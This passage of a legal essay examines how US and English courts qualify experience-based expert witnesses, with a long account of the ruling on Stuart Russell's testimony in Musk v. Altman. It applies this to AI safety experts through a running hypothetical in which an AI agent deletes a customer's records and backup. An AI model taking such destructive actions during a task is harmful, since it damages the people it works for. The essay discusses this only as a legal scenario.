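Courts have been most willing to accept experience when the witness's opinion stayed close to it. *United States v. Protho*, published on FindLaw, concerns a man convicted of grabbing a ten-year-old girl off an Illinois pavement and driving away with her. The only dispute was over the kidnapper's identity. Prosecutors called Matthew Fyie, an engineering manager who had worked at Ford for nearly 30 years, to identify the make, model and year of the vehicle in surveillance videos. The defence objected that he lacked expertise on Ford products. In 2022 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, said it failed to see how that could be.

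The witness who identified the Ford in *Protho* also had a master's degree in mechanical engineering, which the judges mentioned, so the case does not test experience alone. The degree probably mattered little, since engineering courses do not teach students to recognise a particular Ford in a blurred video. It may have mattered more that the defence could check his answer against pictures of Ford's vehicles. The same court upheld the testimony of an FBI video analyst over the objection that his methods lacked peer review, because he had extensive experience that the defence had not challenged. An engineer who recognises a familiar fault in an agent's logs would be making a similar claim.

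In *Fortune Dynamic v. Victoria's Secret* (2010), a company that sold shoes under the brand "Delicious" sued Victoria's Secret for printing the word across a tank top. The trial judge excluded a marketing expert with forty years in the industry who was to testify about how Victoria's Secret had used the word. The Ninth Circuit held that the exclusion was an abuse of discretion.

The court also restored a second expert's survey of young women, in which 54% of those who saw the "Delicious" top thought the two products came from the same or related companies, compared with 43% of a control group who saw a different word. The judges agreed that the survey had real shortcomings but left the jury to weigh them. They allowed the marketing expert to testify without anything comparable to the survey's control group, because someone who knew the trade could help the jury.

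The Ninth Circuit has long set a low standard for qualifying as an expert. *Longoria v. Kodiak Concepts LLC* (2021), a trial judge's ruling available on Midpage, describes it as a "minimal foundation". In one earlier case, 25 years as an insurance consultant and expert witness met that standard. *Engilis*, the Roundup decision, did not raise it, because that case was decided on reliability. An experienced AI researcher in California should therefore still qualify fairly easily, and then face closer questioning about their reasoning.

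In *Cedar Lodge Plantation, LLC v. CSHV Fairway View I, LLC*, the sewage dispute mentioned earlier, a trial judge rejected the environmental expert Suresh Sharma because he had worked mainly on industrial waste. Sharma had collected seven samples of sludge from a pond and concluded that the metals in it came from a neighbouring apartment complex. Jackson (2016) accepted most of his methods but excluded his chart of falling contamination as misleading. The chart plotted only the three samples nearest the apartments, and one that Sharma left out, from near the far end of the pond, had the second-highest level of most metals. In 2017 the judge disqualified Sharma altogether.

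On appeal in *Cedar Lodge* (2018), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed the trial judge on both points. It held that a lack of specialisation should generally affect the weight of testimony and not its admissibility, and that the missing samples were a matter for cross-examination. It upheld the exclusion of one opinion. Sharma had said the metals exceeded a federal standard that depends on how much would leach out of the sludge, but he had never run the leaching test.

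An AI expert who tells the court what a test would have found should likewise have run the test. *Cedar Lodge* is weak authority, however, because the decision is unpublished and so does not generally bind later judges. A court applying the 2023 amendment might also be less forgiving about the chart.

### Witnesses whose experience was not enough

The fullest judicial discussion of what experience can prove comes from a case about a police shooting. In 1987 a Detroit officer shot Lee Berry Jr. in the back after a traffic stop, and a jury awarded his mother six million dollars. Her claim against the city depended on showing that its lax discipline of officers had caused the shooting. Her expert on this was Frederick Postill, a former sheriff.

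In *Berry v. City of Detroit*, Guy (1994), writing for the Sixth Circuit (the federal appeal court for Michigan and nearby states), reviewed Postill's career in detail. Postill had a degree in sociology and a master's in education. He had worked as a deputy sheriff for two years, during which the sheriff fired him twice, apparently for trying to organise a union. He then ran against the sheriff and won, served four years, lost the next election, developed training criteria for the Justice Department, and became a consultant. Nobody at the trial asked what he had done or learned as sheriff, and the only experience of police discipline shown in the record was that he had been disciplined himself.

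Guy then compared two witnesses on bumblebees. An aeronautical engineer could explain how a bumblebee flies without ever having seen one, because the principles of flight are general. If the question were whether bumblebees always take off into the wind, a beekeeper with no scientific training could testify, provided the lawyer first established what the beekeeper had observed. The beekeeper knows no more about flight than the jurors do, "but he has seen a lot more bumblebees than they have."

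Like the beekeeper, Postill could testify only from experience, and he had no observations to support his opinion. Guy suggested it would have helped if Postill had said how many complaints of excessive force his department had when he became sheriff, how far the number fell after he introduced training, and how much further it fell after he made discipline stricter. A former release manager could similarly compare how often agents caused damage before and after her company adopted the missing test.

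The trial judge had accepted Postill as an expert in "police policies and practices". Guy replied that no such field exists, and compared the label to calling a lawyer an expert in "the law" when a divorce lawyer has no special knowledge of patents. "AI safety" is at least as broad, so a lawyer would be wiser to offer a witness as an expert in something narrower, such as testing AI agents before release.

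Guy also explained that electrical engineers all receive similar training, so a judge can assume a good deal about anyone with the degree. A judge can't safely assume as much about a former sheriff, or about someone whose last job title was "alignment lead", so the witness has to supply the detail. However good that detail is, an expert may not state the legal conclusion. Postill could have called the discipline lax, but not "deliberately indifferent", which is the legal test for the city's liability. By the same reasoning, an AI expert could say that the developer left out a test that others ran, but probably not that the developer was negligent.

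Later witnesses have failed because they did not explain how their experience supported their conclusions. In one insurance dispute, an expert named Crawford blamed lightning on a single day in 2016 for all the damage to a house and priced the repairs at $1,654,522. According to the Fifth Circuit, the trial judge found Crawford qualified but excluded his report as unreliable. Mealey's *5th Circuit* (2022) reported that the appeal court agreed because he had not shown how his experience led to his conclusions about the cause.

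*Experts*, from the legal blog 600 Camp, describes another expert, who wanted to testify that a railway crossing was unsafe without active warning devices. He said its pavement was narrow, its angle skewed, its surface rough and its incline steep, but he relied on "education and experience" and cited no guideline or publication. The court excluded him. An AI safety witness who calls a developer's testing "thin" is open to the same objection. Because the field has few agreed standards, she may have to measure that testing against other developers' published testing policies.

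Most of these decisions predate the 2023 amendment, and some judges now treat older cases with suspicion. In April 2024 a trial judge in the Northern District of Illinois found that Seventh Circuit precedent was incompatible with the amended rule, according to Faegre Drinker's *Northern District of Illinois Holds that Seventh Circuit Precedent is Incompatible* (2024). But in 2025 the same court still accepted that an expert's knowledge may come from extensive experience, and still treated qualification and reliability as separate questions. It seems that experts can still qualify through experience under the amended rule.

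### Does experience escape testing?

Poulin (2012), in *Experience-Based Opinion Testimony*, argues that judges often admit an opinion because the witness has an unusual amount of experience, without asking how the witness reasoned from it. Poulin mainly criticises testimony from police officers for the prosecution, who tell juries, for example, that a man circling a car park was checking for surveillance, or that a rented car is a sign of an experienced dealer. Poulin would exclude most of this testimony, and quotes another scholar's complaint that nobody has made a real effort to test whether police definitions of drug slang are right. That complaint is a problem for the rule-makers, who chose drug slang as their example of experience properly used.

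Poulin also discusses a motorcyclist who lost his leg in a collision and said that his motorcycle should have had crash bars. A former police chief who had served on motorcycle patrol testified that the bars on police motorcycles work. He was not an engineer, but the Fifth Circuit held his opinion admissible. But a patrol officer sees what happens to riders who have crash bars, and to know whether the bars helped, he would need to compare those riders with similar riders who had none.

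AI developers can be misled in the same way, because experience teaches people well only if they find out when they were wrong. An engineer who has skipped a test ten times without an accident may sincerely believe it is unnecessary, even though the failure it is meant to catch happens once in a thousand releases.

Poulin proposes treating most opinions based on experience as ordinary witness opinion, unless the witness has a reliable and specialised way of analysing the facts. Judges would also be sceptical of claims to "training and experience", check that the experience fits the opinion, limit inferences from what other people did, and stop witnesses from generalising too far. This approach has much merit for police testimony, but it would exclude too much in an AI case. The former release manager never saw the defendant's release, so she could not give an ordinary witness opinion on it.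 The limit on inferences from other people's conduct would be even worse, because the standard of care depends partly on what other developers did.

The reply to Poulin is that some knowledge comes only from experience, such as knowing which tests AI companies drop under deadline pressure. If judges exclude the people who worked there, the jury will hear about industry practice mainly from the defendant. This reply is strong for questions about what people did, but much weaker for questions about what caused an accident, because somebody can rerun the agent and find out. A judge could reasonably accept experience alone on question (b) and ask for experiments on question (a).

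### What an experienced witness should be able to show

No court requires everything on this list, and judges have wide discretion. But a witness who relies on experience should be ready to answer these questions:

- What exactly did you do, how many times, and on what kind of system?
- Does that experience cover the specific question, or only the general subject?
- What are the steps from what you have seen to what you conclude?
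- Does anyone else in the field reason this way, or does any published source support you?
- How often have your judgements of this kind been wrong, and how would you know?
- Did you examine the system yourself, and run every test whose result you describe?
- Would you have given your employer the same answer on the same evidence?
- Where does your experience run out, and does your opinion stop there?

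## How a US court ruled on an AI safety expert: Stuart Russell in Musk v. Altman

In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in a federal court in California. He alleged that they had turned the charity he had co-founded with the two men into a business that enriched its insiders. He later added Microsoft as a defendant, claiming that its investments had helped them do it.

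Musk's lawyers wanted Stuart Russell to testify to the jury about the dangers of AI. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a widely used AI textbook. OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude him. Her ruling of 25 March 2026 is the clearest US example so far of a judge deciding whether to admit an expert on AI safety.

### OpenAI's objections

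OpenAI relied on Rule 702 and Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. In its coverage of the hearing on 13 March, Local News Matters reported that OpenAI did not dispute Russell's academic credentials. The company argued that his opinions lacked scientific support and were only his personal views. It also argued that they were irrelevant because he had not examined OpenAI's safety practices.

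The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* quotes the motion as describing Russell as a "prominent AI doomer" who had "made a career giving public lectures warning that AI might kill off humanity". The Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of a double standard. It pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and that OpenAI warns in its charter of a late-stage race to build advanced AI without enough safety precautions. The group had its own dispute with OpenAI, which had served it with a sweeping subpoena during the lawsuit.

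Calling a witness a doomer suggests bias at most, which lawyers can explore in cross-examination, and does not show that he is unqualified. Altman's signature would not have helped Russell much either, because it shows that Altman took the risk seriously, whereas Rule 702 requires the witness to have a reliable basis for what he says about it. The charter was more useful to Musk. If OpenAI itself named a race as a danger, testimony about why companies race is relevant to whether OpenAI kept to its mission.

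### Qualified in three sentences

Russell's report offered four opinions, which Gonzalez Rogers set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026):

1. AI is a powerful technology that will transform society.
2. Unless people invest in understanding and controlling it, AI carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society.
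3. Companies and governments have very strong reasons to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a very broad range of tasks, even though it is risky.
4. If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

She admitted the first three and excluded the fourth.

In three sentences, the judge found Russell qualified to testify on "the transformative power of AI, its risks, and the incentives driving it", because he is a professor of computer science at Berkeley, has studied AI for nearly fifty years, and has published extensively on it, including on safety. She did not say which of these facts mattered most or what an AI safety expert needs to have done, and she had no reason to, because nobody disputed his credentials. So it is hard to guess how she would treat a witness with four years' experience and a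 few papers online.

Gonzalez Rogers also rejected the relevance objection. She held that Russell could help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit, even though he had no opinion on OpenAI's specific safety practices. Musk's theory was that the founders had set up a charity because AI was powerful and dangerous, and Russell's first two opinions explained why someone might think so. She added that these opinions were not unfairly prejudicial given that Musk had his own for-profit AI company. She did not explain why this mattered, but presumably jurors alarmed by Russell would have been as wary of Musk as of OpenAI.

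The same two opinions would be much less help to the customer in the deleted-records case, who would still need other witnesses to testify about what caused the deletion and what careful developers did.

### Incentives, and fifty years of experience

OpenAI separately objected that the third opinion rested on "nothing more than Russell's say-so" and an anonymous news article, which is the *ipse dixit* objection from *Joiner*. Gonzalez Rogers pointed to Russell's experience in the field, including his work on AI safety policy and his part in founding the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. She cited *Fortune Dynamic*, the shoe-brand case, in which forty years in an industry had been enough for a marketing expert. She also noted that Russell had cited evidence of massive private investment in AI.

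The appeal to experience is the weaker of the two. The judge did not describe Russell giving the explanation that the rule-makers' note requires when a witness relies on experience. The expert in *Fortune Dynamic* had spent his career in the trade he testified about, whereas Russell has worked mainly in a university. His third opinion is about why companies and governments behave as they do, which is closer to economics than to computer science. Co-founding an association may show that colleagues respect him, but it is not an outside check like a medical register.

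The investment evidence is better support, since companies that knowingly invest heavily in a risky technology probably have strong reasons for doing so. A stricter judge could still have excluded the opinion, and an appeals court might well have upheld that decision.

### The probabilities of extinction

Russell stated his fourth opinion without a number, but he supported it partly with estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. OpenAI objected to this support, calling the estimates hearsay that he had not analysed himself. At the hearing, Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt the figures as his own.

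That concession probably decided the matter. Gonzalez Rogers quoted the Ninth Circuit's 2023 ruling in *United States v. Shih* that an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay". *Shih* was a criminal case, where "testimonial" hearsay raises a constitutional problem that does not arise between private parties in a civil case. But civil courts also stop experts from merely repeating what others have said. Experts who rely on outside estimates must apply some judgement of their own to them. Russell might have done this by explaining who made the estimates, what reasoning lay behind them, and how well such forecasters had done before.

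The judge also excluded the fourth opinion under Rule 403, "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities". The numbers understandably worried her, because jurors who hear that everyone might soon die may find it hard to concentrate on the duties of a charity.

The published accounts differ on whose numbers these were. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that Russell had determined a risk of 1 to 3% a year over ten years. If the risk were the same each year, that would come to between about 10% and 26% over the decade. By the same account, Musk's lawyers put no figure on the risk and cited industry leaders' estimates only to support the view that it existed. In the order, the judge attributed the probabilities to other people. OpenAI's lawyer may have attributed to Russell a figure that he had only quoted, or the two accounts may refer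 to different figures. Even if the figure was his own, Russell would have been in difficulty, because he would have needed a method to support it.

### Why the judge let in a stranger number

In the same order, the court admitted an estimate that looks at least as speculative. Musk's damages expert, the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan, attributed 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. Musk's claim could have reached $134 billion.

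Wazzan based his range on Musk's share of the early funding, the stake Musk would have had under an ownership table the founders drew up in 2017, Musk's present stake in his own company xAI, and Musk's contributions other than money. OpenAI and Microsoft objected that this was not an accepted method and that Wazzan had picked whichever factors suited him. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the lack of an accepted method did not bar his testimony, because the facts were novel and Silicon Valley start-ups are peculiar to value. Any cherry-picking would affect the weight given to his testimony, not its admissibility. She also relied on Wazzan's experience of funding start-ups through his venture capital firm. Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* reported that she planned to admit him even though she found him "not particularly persuasive".

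Wazzan gave his own estimate and showed how he reached it. Russell's side had disowned the extinction figures, so nobody could cross-examine Russell on how he reached them. An AI safety researcher who wants to give a probability should therefore follow Wazzan's example by stating her inputs, explaining why each one matters, and defending the result as her own. This could well be enough for an estimate of how often agents delete data, but it might not be for a forecast of human extinction, which has no past cases for comparison.

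The order's other rulings on experts were less important. At Microsoft's request, the court barred David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's expert on charities, from discussing Microsoft's conduct because his report had not covered it. The court rejected Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from calling three experts he considered repetitive. It also granted Microsoft's request to keep the family-court history of its own expert, Jonathan Arnold, from the jury because that history was irrelevant to his qualifications.

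### How far the exclusion went

The lawyers soon disagreed about what the judge had excluded. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, prepared a slide for Russell's testimony that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event, and OpenAI objected. Piedmont Exedra describes the argument on 30 April, before the jury came in. Molo said the order barred only numerical estimates, a reasonable reading, since the judge had objected only to the numbers. She told him that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all, though she could have excluded just the numbers and let Russell explain in words how a catastrophe might happen.

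Her reason had also changed. In March she had found the probabilities unsupported, but in April she said that the case was about a charitable trust. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. Her April reason would not apply there, because the risks would be the subject of the case, but a witness would still have to justify any probability he gave.

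NTD also quotes her telling Molo that Russell could testify "to the risks I've found credible". She was probably speaking loosely, since the jury decides whether to believe an expert.

### What the jury heard

Russell testified on 4 May, at $5,000 an hour. An Associated Press story, which the Jamaica Gleaner ran as *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), reports that he listed racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users into psychosis as risks of AI. Local News Matters reports that he also spoke of people "with evil intent" using AI to do more damage, and called making AI systems safe "an unsolved scientific problem".

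Russell spent much of his testimony on the race to build AGI. He said the first few companies to succeed could "control a majority of economic activity on the planet", and that stakes this large might make safety a secondary concern. Some people would call that outcome a catastrophe in itself, so the line the judge had drawn was not sharp. In cross-examination, a lawyer told him that Musk's company Tesla was also developing AGI, and asked if the same financial incentives would apply to Musk. Russell said he did not know what Tesla was doing, but that they would if the lawyer's claim was true.

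The jury still heard from Musk that AI might kill everyone. He was explaining why he had helped found OpenAI, and a witness may generally explain his own motives without being an expert on the danger behind them. So the most alarming claim in the trial came from a businessman with a stake in the result, while the judge had told the only computer scientist testifying as an expert to avoid the subject. She had good reasons for each decision. But excluding expert testimony on a topic does not always keep the topic from the jury, and jurors may then hear about it only from people who know less.

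Musk called Russell as his only expert on AI technology. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) points out that Russell's role did not include assessing OpenAI's internal safety policies, and that his testimony did not by itself show that OpenAI had broken a commitment. Two other witnesses testified more directly about OpenAI's conduct, but neither testified as an expert on AI.

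The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, a former member of an OpenAI safety team, testified that the company became more focused on products and dissolved her team in 2024. She appeared as an ordinary witness to what she had seen, so the court did not have to decide whether her experience made her an expert. But she also said that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without work like her team's, which is close to an expert opinion.

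The other was Schizer, whom Molo asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a charity's board could not accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. When OpenAI's lawyer suggested that he knew nothing about AI technology, he replied that he did not need to, because he was there to explain what a charity's board must do. This is a good answer on fit, but it would not work in the deleted-records case, where the jury would need to know what the missing review involved and whether it would have caught the fault.

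### The verdict, and the cases that may follow

On 18 May the jury decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, this disposed of both claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The jury never reached whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the verdict does not show what jurors thought of Russell's testimony. Musk promised to appeal, but an appeal court would have little reason to review the exclusion of the fourth opinion, which did not concern when he sued.

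The order does not bind other judges, but they may cite it because there is little else to cite. A lawyer offering a less famous witness should be careful about relying on it, because Russell is one of the best-known AI researchers in the world, and the case was a dispute about a charity in which the jury did not have to decide what a careful developer would have done. The ruling is a better guide to how judges may treat forecasts. If Gonzalez Rogers would not let Russell pass on other people's estimates of catastrophe, a less accomplished witness is unlikely to be allowed to.

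No other US court appears to have admitted or excluded an AI safety expert between that order and early December 2026, although many such rulings go unreported. The next ruling will most likely come from one of several early-stage suits over harm linked to chatbots. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a North Carolina couple's claim that Google negligently put a dangerous version of its Gemini AI on school laptops. That case reached federal court in California only in November. If either case goes to trial, the plaintiffs will probably need an expert on what the developer could have foreseen about its own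 chatbot, and opinions as general as Russell's would not be enough.

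## How English courts decide who is an expert: the common law test and Part 35

Suppose the customer in the deleted-records case sues in the High Court in London. A judge will almost certainly try the claim without a jury, and the customer will need the court's permission to call an expert. Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules governs that permission. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 35* defines an expert as anyone instructed to give or prepare expert evidence for the proceedings, but it does not specify what qualifies a person for that role.

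English courts decide separately whether expert evidence is admissible, mostly under judge-made law, and whether the case reasonably requires it, under Part 35. A researcher with twenty years' experience could satisfy the court on admissibility and still never testify if the judge can decide the dispute without her evidence.

### Who may give an opinion

Section 3 of the Civil Evidence Act 1972 lets a witness give an opinion on any relevant matter on which they are "qualified to give expert evidence". Parliament did not define what qualifies someone. Relevant matters include the issues in the case itself, so an expert may in theory tell the judge that an AI developer was negligent. Hodge (2017), in *Expert Evidence*, a lecture he gave as a judge of the UK Supreme Court, calls this freedom more apparent than real. The judge has to answer the legal question anyway, and would give an expert's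 view of it very little weight.

To decide who qualifies, judges often use three questions from *R v Bonython*, a South Australian case of 1984:

1. Would someone without special knowledge or experience be unable to form a sound judgement on the matter?
2. Does the matter belong to a body of knowledge or experience that is organised or recognised enough for a court to treat it as reliable?
3. Has this witness learned enough about it, by study or experience, to give an opinion of value?

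In the deleted-records case, a judge would clearly need expert help to work out why a model deleted a backup. Whether the witness has learned enough depends on the individual. The difficult requirement for AI safety is an organised or recognised body of knowledge, because it tests the field and a researcher cannot meet it through her own ability, however great.

### A solicitor, a police sergeant and a sewer manager

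English law has accepted self-taught experts since at least *R v Silverlock* (1894), in which a solicitor gave evidence about handwriting. According to the Open University, he had built up his knowledge as an amateur over ten years. A textbook passage on judy.legal adds that he had several times compared handwriting for use as evidence, but had never testified as an expert before. He met the court's test, which Padley (2023) quotes in *A Practical Guide to the Use of Expert Evidence in Criminal Cases*: "is he peritus? Is he skilled? Has he an adequate knowledge?"

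This is encouraging for an AI researcher who learned by running experiments at home. But according to the same textbook passage, courts had not accepted police officers as handwriting experts "merely as such". The solicitor had spent years practising the exact skill in dispute, whereas a police officer might only have worked near it. Many people at AI companies have likewise worked near safety testing without doing it themselves. The Crown Prosecution Service also warns in its guidance for criminal cases that courts do not want "enthusiastic amateurs". Silverlock's solicitor was himself an amateur, so a court must look at how much the witness has learned.

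Judges have since explained what a witness who relies on experience should disclose. In *Myers v The Queen* (2015), which Hodge discusses, prosecutors in Bermuda called a police sergeant as an expert on local gangs. He had patrolled their streets for years, knew most members by name, had studied the signs they painted on walls, and had trained with the FBI. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Bermuda, upheld the use of his evidence. It said that such a witness must have assembled a balanced body of specialised knowledge, and that mere anecdote must not "assume the robe of expertise". He must also explain how he reached each conclusion and identify the source of particular information. The former release manager who had worked on fourteen releases would need much the same records in London as in California.

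The most useful recent decision on experience is the Court of Appeal's *Brendon v Water Plus* (2024). A company claimed back more than £150,000 in sewerage charges, arguing that the sewer outside its premises was private. The water companies called Tony Griffiths, a technical manager at one of them with almost 39 years in the industry. He said that public sewers tend to be larger and better built than private ones, and that this one looked public. The trial judge accepted his description of the pipe but excluded his opinions, finding nothing to show that Griffiths was qualified and calling the evidence on that point "entirely self-serving".

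The appeal judges overturned this ruling. According to the Expert Witness Institute's summary, the trial judge had not given an adequate reason for finding a man with 39 years' experience unqualified. Whether his evidence served his employer affected only the weight of that evidence, not his qualification. Part 35 did not apply to him because nobody had instructed him as an expert for the proceedings.

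So the developer in the deleted-records case could ask its own safety engineer to give opinions about testing when she testifies about what she did. The customer has no such employee to call. The Court of Appeal left judges some protection against abuse. For example, if a judge had allowed each side one independent expert and the developer then had three engineers give opinions on the same questions, the judge could exclude those opinions for evading Part 35.

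### *Kennedy v Cordia*: the carer who slipped on ice

The fullest modern guidance is in the UK Supreme Court's *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP* (2016). In December 2010, Tracey Kennedy, a home carer in Glasgow, slipped on an icy path on her way to a client and injured her wrist. Her employer, Cordia, had recorded its carers falling on ice an average of four times a year since 2005, and 16 times in 2010. But it had never considered in its risk assessments whether to give carers grips to attach to their shoes.

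Kennedy's expert was Lenford Greasly, an engineer and former factory inspector who had carried out or revised between 50 and 100 risk assessments. He cited research on the grips, including an American study in which elderly people who wore them had 90% fewer falls. He reported that Royal Mail and several local councils issued the grips to staff, and he criticised Cordia for rating the risk as "tolerable". When Cordia's lawyer questioned him, he seems to have agreed that he could not say whether grips would have made a difference to Kennedy that night, though he later said they would probably have reduced the risk.

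The customer's experts must say almost the same thing about the missing test: that it works, that other developers ran it, and that the defendant misjudged the risk of leaving it out. They would probably face the same awkward question about whether the test would have prevented this particular accident.

Kennedy won at trial and then lost on appeal in Scotland. Barrett, in *Supreme Court gives guidance on the admissibility and use of expert evidence*, reports that the Scottish appeal judges doubted whether health and safety was a field with a recognised body of science and experience at all. The Supreme Court restored her victory and set out four considerations for admitting an expert:

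- whether the evidence will help the court
- whether the witness has the necessary knowledge and experience
- whether the witness presents and assesses the evidence impartially
- whether a reliable body of knowledge or experience supports it

The court applied a more relaxed test to facts an expert collects about practice in her field than to her opinions. The court must need her opinion, but the facts only have to help, because otherwise a party might have to call many factual witnesses. The relaxed test would suit an expert on question (b), who could collect the testing policies of ten developers and save the court from hearing from all ten.

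*Kennedy* is a Scottish case, but Lord Hodge, who wrote the judgment with Lord Reed, thinks it may help in English cases because the two systems differ little on this subject. They may differ on impartiality, however. Foulis (2016), in *Experts reassessed*, reads *Kennedy* as making a partisan expert's evidence inadmissible, whereas the judges in *Brendon* treated independence as a matter of weight. *Brendon* is the safer guide in England, at least for an employee not instructed under Part 35.

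The Supreme Court also added a burden that could be heavy for parties calling AI safety experts. Judges can easily accept that a recognised scientific discipline is reliable. As Foulis explains, a party whose expert comes from outside one must prove both that the field's methods are valid and that the expert is qualified. A barrister calling an AI safety researcher may therefore have to start by showing that the field's methods are sound.

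The court accepted expert evidence on health and safety practice, which is somewhat encouraging for AI safety, but health and safety had more support as a field. Greasly could cite a government regulator's advice and belonged to a professional institute with chartered members. Cordia had used a risk scale published by the British Standards Institution. Its lawyer also conceded that health and safety practice could be a subject for experts, and an AI developer's lawyer will probably not concede the same about AI safety.

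### Bankers, swaps and the body of expertise

English judges usually take their test for a body of expertise from *Barings v Coopers & Lybrand* (2001). Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had brought down Barings bank with unauthorised bets on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Companies in the group sued their auditors for failing to detect his trading. The auditors' experts replied that his reported profits were so implausible, given the risks he was supposedly taking, that any competent bank would have investigated without an auditor's help.

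The claimants asked the judge, Evans-Lombe, to strike out all or part of the experts' reports. According to Maitland Chambers' *Barings PLC (In Liquidation) & anor v Coopers & Lybrand*, they argued that the experts were relying on their own experience rather than any objective standard of banking practice. The judge refused, saying that expert evidence is admissible where there is "a recognised expertise governed by recognised standards and rules of conduct" and the witness knows it well enough. He was prepared to accept, at least at that early stage, that managing an investment bank's derivatives trading met this description.

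The decision shows that a field need not be a science, but the reasons are less helpful to AI safety than the result. isurv's *Barings plc v Coopers & Lybrand* quotes the judge as finding it "very significant" that investment banking was highly regulated, that its practitioners needed licences, and that the regulator had set standards of competence, none of which is true of AI safety.

In *Darby Properties v Lloyds Bank* (2016), by contrast, the court refused permission for expert evidence. The claimants said that the bank had mis-sold them interest-rate hedging products, contracts meant to protect borrowers from changes in interest rates, and wanted an expert to help show that the products were unsuitable and the bank's explanations inadequate. According to Sivathillainathan's summary in *A recognised body of derivatives expertise*, Master Matthews, a judge who dealt with the case before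 trial, reasoned that derivatives experts did not belong to a regulated professional body as doctors and architects do, so a witness could only say what he personally would have done. Anderson, in *The taxonomy of evidence*, paraphrases the master as accepting that some people may know a lot about these products, but holding that this is not the same as a body of expertise with recognised rules of conduct.

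A developer's lawyer could copy that argument into an AI case almost word for word. Plenty of people know a lot about AI agents.

Other judges had been more willing to allow expert evidence on similar facts. In *St Dominic's v RBS*, another dispute about hedging, the judge allowed an expert because such evidence could act as a "yardstick" for what the bank's duty required. vLex's *Courts Consider Admissibility Of Expert Evidence In Mis-Selling Claims* adds that he was also concerned that the customer knew much less about the products than the bank did. Sivathillainathan, a solicitor, thinks *Darby* was wrong. He points out that the Financial Conduct Authority sets rules for people who advise on derivatives and keeps a list of those who may advise retail customers, which looks much like a regulated profession. In an earlier case, the trial judge had found a derivatives adviser's evidence very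 helpful.

Maitland Chambers' *London Executive Aviation Ltd v Royal Bank Of Scotland Plc (2017)* describes a later hedging case in which the court, as in *Darby*, thought the proposed evidence was unlikely to come from a recognised expertise in the *Barings* sense.

Expert Evidence's *Darby Properties Ltd v Lloyds Bank plc* raises the most important objection for AI, which is that the master's reasoning, taken to its conclusion, would bar experts from any field whose principles are new. The firm has an interest in this argument because it supplies expert witnesses, but the argument is right. New technology tends to injure people before anyone has organised a profession around it, and judges know least about the subject in those cases.

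A court could also distinguish *Darby*. The judges in the hedging cases had detailed conduct rules to apply, and they thought they could read the rules and the contracts themselves. A judge has far fewer rules to apply on testing AI agents, and cannot learn from the contract why the agent misread an instruction.

One part of *Darby* helps the customer. According to Anderson, the master held that evidence about market practice and a product's features is factual, even when it comes from a specialist, and needs no permission under Part 35. On that view, the former release manager could describe how her companies tested agents without the court having to find that she is an expert. She would still need permission to say that the defendant's testing was inadequate. In practice the line is hard to draw, because a witness who describes how carefully her own companies tested invites the judge to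 compare them with the defendant.

### Apple's objection to the "app and payments" experts

The most helpful decision for AI safety is the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Kent v Apple* (2023). Rachael Kent alleged, on behalf of British iPhone and iPad users, that Apple had abused its control of the App Store and overcharged them. She wanted to call one expert on the app industry and another on payment systems. Apple objected that she had not shown that either field had a recognised expertise with recognised standards.

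The tribunal allowed both. It held that a modern court must look at the particular person's qualifications or experience, and does not require an "organised branch of knowledge". The court must be satisfied that the evidence draws on a recognised expertise and that there is "identifiable rigour" in the witness's knowledge and methods. The tribunal gave three examples of people who might meet this test: an academic relying on accumulated data and the usual standards of academic work, a consultant describing patterns across many assignments, and someone who had worked in the industry for a long time describing its invariable practice.

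The first two apply easily to AI. The third is harder to apply, because companies have been selling AI agents for only a few years and have changed their testing as the models improved. There may be no invariable practice to describe.

Kent had not yet named her experts, and Apple wanted the tribunal to wait until she did. The tribunal gave permission at once and left Apple free to object when the reports arrived. Kent had argued, among other things, that Apple could explain the industry through its own employees while she had nobody to do so. The customer in the deleted-records case could make the same argument against the developer.

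The tribunal also allowed each side an expert on IT, mobile and internet security. Apple and Kent had agreed on this, so nobody asked whether computer security was a recognised body of expertise, even though many people in that field have no licence either. A field seems able to avoid that question if lawyers are used to it, and lawyers may get used to AI safety before it has a professional body.

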